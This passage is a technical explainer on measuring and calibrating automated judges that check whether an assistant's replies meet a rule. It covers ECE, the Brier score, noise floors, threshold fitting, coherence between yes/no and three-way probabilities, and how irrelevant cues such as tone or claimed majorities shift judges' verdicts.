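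| Jev's "confidence" | (k × highest probability − 1) ÷ (k − 1) | 0.40 |
| Laya's "confidence" | 1 − entropy ÷ log k | 0.18 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. Jev's formula also depends on the number of options. A top probability of 0.60 becomes a confidence of 0.40 with three options and 0.20 with two. A developer who switches from three labels to yes/no and keeps the old confidence threshold therefore makes the check stricter without meaning to.

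### Calibration error and the Brier score

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often replies meet the rule. For example, about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 should meet the rule. Calibration describes groups of replies, so it can't show that any particular verdict is right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts labelled replies into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of replies that met the rule, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of replies in each bin:

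ECE = Σ (replies in bin ÷ all replies) × |share that met the rule − average score|

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the reply met the rule and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures. Here is an invented judge that gives only two different scores:

| Score | Replies | Met the rule | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
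| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The first judge has an ECE of 0.075 and a Brier score of 0.20. Of these replies, 57.5% met the rule, so a judge that ignored the replies and always returned 0.575 would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.24. A perfect ECE therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell which replies meet the rule.

Published figures are often hard to compare because researchers define the measures differently. Some compute ECE from the probability of "met" and others from the probability of whichever verdict the judge chose. For the Brier score, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* sums the squared errors over all options, while *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of combining many LLM judges, counts only one probability per item. In a two-option check, the first method gives twice the score of the second.

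### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated judge will have an ECE above zero on a limited sample. If 25 replies each have a true 0.7 chance of meeting the rule, the share that meet it will differ somewhat from 0.7. The expected gap in a bin is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the average probability and n is the number of replies, which gives 0.07 here. For the same judge, the formula gives a total ECE of about 0.05 with 400 replies spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.01 with 8,000.

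Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that this "noise floor" persists as the data grows if the analyst keeps narrowing the bins so that each holds only a few observations. Wider bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out within a bin. They recommend a measure without bins, which sorts the replies by score, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and score, and measures how widely the total varies. For a calibrated judge, this measure shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

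The upward bias in ECE is worst for the best-calibrated judges, according to *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022). A comparison of two framings should therefore use the same replies and the same bins for both. The developer can estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated judge would get by treating each score as the true probability, drawing random outcomes from it and computing the ECE. An observed ECE is weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is clearly above the values this simulation usually gives.

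### What researchers have measured

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), which covers BERT and RoBERTa, is the standard early reference for NLI classifiers. Researchers now generally accept that fine-tuned models of this type are fairly well calibrated, and they correct the remaining error with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. For example, a temperature of 1.5 changes a yes/no probability of 0.90 to 0.81. The calibration results come from an older generation of models and don't establish that a classifier stays calibrated on long customer conversations.

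The closest recent evidence on single requirements comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who gave two typed decision models the same yes-or-no criteria both as a yes/no question and as a choice among MET, UNMET and CANNOT_ASSESS, with the same definitions of "met" and "unmet" each time. The table gives the ECE of the probability of "met". The last row estimates the floor by applying the formula above to scores spread evenly over the bins, so the true floor could be lower.

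| | Chemistry answers, 819 checks | Chemistry answers, 8,392 checks | Health chatbot replies, 406 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes/no | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| Jev, three options | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| Decider, yes/no | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.148 |
| Decider, three options | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.139 |
| Approximate noise floor | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.045 |

On the chemistry answers, Jev was better calibrated with yes/no questions than with entailment hypotheses, and the sample is large enough that this is unlikely to be noise. The Decider's calibration on the same sample was almost identical with both formats, and neither model showed a clear difference on the health replies. A benefit seen in one model on one kind of material is not a general reason to prefer yes/no questions. Calibration also varies with the setting, since Sharma and colleagues found Jev systematically underconfident on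 their synthetic tickets and emails.

Removing the definitions from the yes/no question did far more harm than changing the options. Jev's accuracy on the smaller chemistry sample fell from 80.1% to 69.4%, because it accepted many more answers that the graders had rejected. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.056 to 0.077, so a developer who checked calibration alone would have missed most of the harm.

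Rao and Callison-Burch give no calibration figures for their LLM judges, which returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability. There appear to be no published calibration figures for LLM judges on met-or-not-met criteria. The closest available evidence is a test in *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026), which introduces a family of typed decision models. Five LLMs had to state a probability for every option in questions about business documents. Jothi looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of a model's answers were right, and found none for any of the LLMs. The smallest Beveridge model could handle 76% of the decisions at that accuracy.

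Jothi attributes the LLMs' failure to the way they report confidence. The test treats all answers with the same confidence as a group, so if an LLM gives 0.95 to a large share of its answers and only 92% of those are right, no threshold can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. The developer of the competing product produced this result on a benchmark it built, with the LLMs' reasoning switched off or set low. The result provides little evidence about an LLM judge whose probabilities come from its next-token scores.

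### Fitting a threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the developer can work out the threshold from costs. Suppose the shop pays £1 to have a person review a reply and loses £20 when it sends one that breaks the rule. Sending a reply with score p costs £20 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than £1 when p is above 0.95. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake).

If the scores aren't calibrated, the developer has to fit the threshold on replies that people have labelled. The shop might want at least 95% of the replies it sends without review to follow the rule. The obvious method is to try thresholds from the lowest upwards and keep the first one where at least 95% of the labelled replies that pass it follow the rule. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested this method 190 times on new data that resembled the calibration data, and it missed the target in 147 of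 the tests. The estimate often reaches the target by luck at a threshold that is too low, and the method stops there.

A safer method, Learn then Test, met its guarantee in all 190. It starts at the highest threshold and works down. At each step it calculates how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if the true accuracy were only 95%. It continues while that chance is 5% or less and stops at the first threshold that fails. If 96 of the 100 replies above a threshold kept the rule, the shop can't rely on that threshold, because a true rate of 95% would produce 96 or more in 44% of samples. With 200 replies above the threshold, at least 196 must have kept the rule. With fewer than 59, even a perfect result isn't enough. For a target of 99%, the minimum is 299 replies.

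*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses LLM judges to decide whether an answer is correct. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold fitted on human labels, which limits the error rate among the verdicts it gives.

The labelled replies need to contain about the same proportion of breaches as real traffic. Suppose a threshold passes 90% of the replies that follow the rule and 10% of those that break it. If 15% of all replies are breaches, 98% of the replies that pass follow the rule. If the shop adds breaches until they make up half the sample, only 90% of the replies that pass follow the rule, and the shop could reject a threshold that works well on real traffic. Extra breaches are useful for comparing prompts, but the shop has to give them less weight when it fits a threshold.

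The shop should also test the threshold on replies that it didn't use for fitting. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* fits on a random half of the data, tests on the other half and repeats this 100 times. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the most accurate threshold for Jev's yes/no scores on one set of chemistry answers was 0.58. On a different set, that threshold was 78.9% accurate, while 0.5 was 80.1% accurate. A threshold can also fail when the kind of text changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* fitted a threshold to Jev's sorting of English requests, and it met its 95% target in only 8 of 51 versions in other languages.

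Each framing needs its own threshold. Jothi fitted separate temperatures for yes/no questions and for questions with several options. For the smallest model, the temperatures were 1.5 for yes/no questions and 1.2 for the others, while for a larger model they were 1.0 and 1.2. Neither form was consistently more overconfident, even within one model family. Adjusting the temperature can't settle whether to keep or drop the neutral label, because that choice determines what the score is supposed to predict.

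### Do a judge's answers fit together?

A judge can be calibrated on each kind of question and still give contradictory probabilities for a single reply, such as 0.7 for "met" and 0.6 for "not met". Li and colleagues tested this kind of coherence on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. A hundred were NLI pairs with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. The other 60 came from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with passages from papers, and had the labels affirmative, negative and inconclusive.

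Nine questions asked for each of the three labels, X, how likely it was that the label is X, that it is not X, and that it is one of the other two. A tenth question asked which label applies. Every question repeated the definitions of the labels, so it always included the full set of possibilities. The probabilities of "X" and "not X" should therefore add up to 1, which can be checked without knowing the right answer.

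The researchers compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, once using Qwen's next-token probabilities and once asking Qwen to state probabilities. The table covers the 480 pairs of "X" and "not X".

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
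| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its errors were larger than repeating identical requests would produce, which is a distance of only 0.013. Its errors were also largest near 0.5, where they matter most for a threshold of 0.5. When Jev gave "X" a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the distance averaged 0.142, compared with 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

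Judged by its first-token scores, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its opposite in 41% of pairs, while its stated probabilities leaned slightly towards "yes" to both. The model, items and question wording were the same, so the way a developer extracts the probability can reverse the direction of the error. Jev's advantage over the first-token scores isn't just a result of more extreme probabilities. On the pairs where both gave "X" a similar probability, the distance was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for the first-token scores.

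Asking a yes/no question instead of a three-way one can change the probability a model gives the same label. In the NLI items, "Is it true that the label is entailment?" offers two options, and the standard question, "Which label applies?", offers three. Both use the same premise, hypothesis and definitions, so the two probabilities for a label should be equal. Across all 160 items, they differed by an average of 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen's first-token scores. A difference of 0.09 can move a score from 0.55 to 0.46 and reverse a verdict.

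Part of the reason is that Jev gives too much probability to each label when asked about it alone. Its three yes/no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, while its three-way probabilities always add up to 1. But dividing the yes/no probabilities by their total didn't bring them closer to the three-way ones, and the difference between the two became 0.096. No simple formula converts one kind of score into the other, and Jev's developer also warns against using a threshold chosen for one kind with the other.

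This seems to conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that Jev gave nearly the same verdicts with yes/no and with three options. In their test, though, Jev never chose the third option, CANNOT_ASSESS, and never gave it a probability above 0.29. In Li and colleagues' material, "neutral" and "inconclusive" are often the right answer. A judge that always sees the full transcript is closer to Rao and Callison-Burch's case, while one that often sees only the final reply is closer to Li and colleagues'.

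The study is small and used one LLM, with its reasoning turned off, and one wording for each question. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two", which mean the same thing, differed by 0.06, so ordinary sensitivity to wording may explain much of the apparent difficulty with logic.

### Asking both ways and averaging

One remedy is to ask both questions and average the answers. If the judge gives 0.7 to "met" and 0.6 to "not met", the second answer implies 0.4 for "met", and the average is (0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.55. Averaging removes the bias completely if the judge adds the same amount to every "yes". In this example, the judge would have added 0.15 to unbiased probabilities of 0.55 for "met" and 0.45 for "not met".

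In practice the two leans can differ. Li and colleagues didn't test averaging, but their figures show how it would change the average lean. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the average probability of "X" should be one third. The table shows how far the average probability was from one third, first for the direct question and then after averaging with the answer implied by "not X".

| | "X" alone | After averaging |
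|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.020 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.095 | +0.037 |
| Qwen, stated | +0.009 | −0.019 |

Averaging would more than halve the lean of Jev and of Qwen's first-token scores, though Qwen's scores would then lean the other way. It would make Qwen's stated probabilities slightly worse, because almost all of their lean was in the negated question. The remaining lean also depends on the material. For Jev, it would be less than 0.01 on the NLI items but 0.04 on the medical ones.

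Averaging can't correct a mistake that both answers share. If the judge takes the customer's own mention of an order number as confirmation, it may give 0.9 to "met" and 0.1 to "not met". These add up to 1, so averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.1 still gives 0.9. A convention that the rule doesn't state will also affect both answers in the same way.

In the entailment framing, the probabilities for "The assistant kept the rule" and "The assistant broke the rule" may sum to less than 1 without any error. The classifier at the start of this section gave 0.30 to entailment and 0.10 to contradiction. If the developer tests the two statements as separate hypotheses, a consistent classifier should return about 0.30 and 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is the probability that the conversation doesn't settle the matter. Averaging 0.30 with 1 − 0.10 gives 0.60, a modest pass that hides the lack of evidence. Li and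 colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether the label is "not entailment", which includes neutral.

The size of the disagreement is more useful than the average in such cases. The shop could have a person check a reply whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, and tune those limits on labelled replies. For Jev, this will mostly pick out replies whose scores were near 0.5 anyway, but for Qwen's first-token scores it will also pick out replies where the model was confident, because the contradictions were just as large there.

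### Calibrated and still biased

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether good calibration protects a judge from irrelevant cues. Eight typed decision models and seven LLMs chose the better of two answers. The researchers then made a change that shouldn't affect the choice, such as reversing the order of the answers or adding a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse one. They counted a model as biased in a test if the change altered clearly more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent again.

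Every typed model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. Expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary preference questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, but the better-calibrated models weren't less biased. Perplexity's Decider was among the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07, but a claim that the majority favored one answer changed 26% of its verdicts beyond chance. The figure was 6% for Qwen3.8-27B, the LLM from which Perplexity built Decider.

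These findings are compatible because the calibration figures come from the original prompts. A judge's confidence can match its accuracy on those prompts even if it makes errors when a cue appears. Even if some of the calibration data contained the cue, ECE averages over all the data, so errors in a small group can have little effect on it.

The cues were generally less likely to change a verdict that a model had given with a high probability. Across all but two of the tests, they changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In the other two, an emotional tone or an invented citation added to the better answer changed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not account for the whole drop.

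Cues can also change a score without changing the verdict. In the tests of order, tone, citations and claimed majorities, the typical typed model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. Many such shifts would change the decision at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.5.

When the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, neither position had an advantage, and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Averaging can't remove the effect of tone, because the emotional wording is there in both orders. Asking about both "met" and "not met" wouldn't remove it from a requirement check either.

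All these tests compared two answers, so the effects may differ in size when a judge checks one reply against a rule. The shop can measure this by taking labelled replies that break its rule, adding a heartfelt apology to each without changing the delivery date, and counting how many now score above the threshold.
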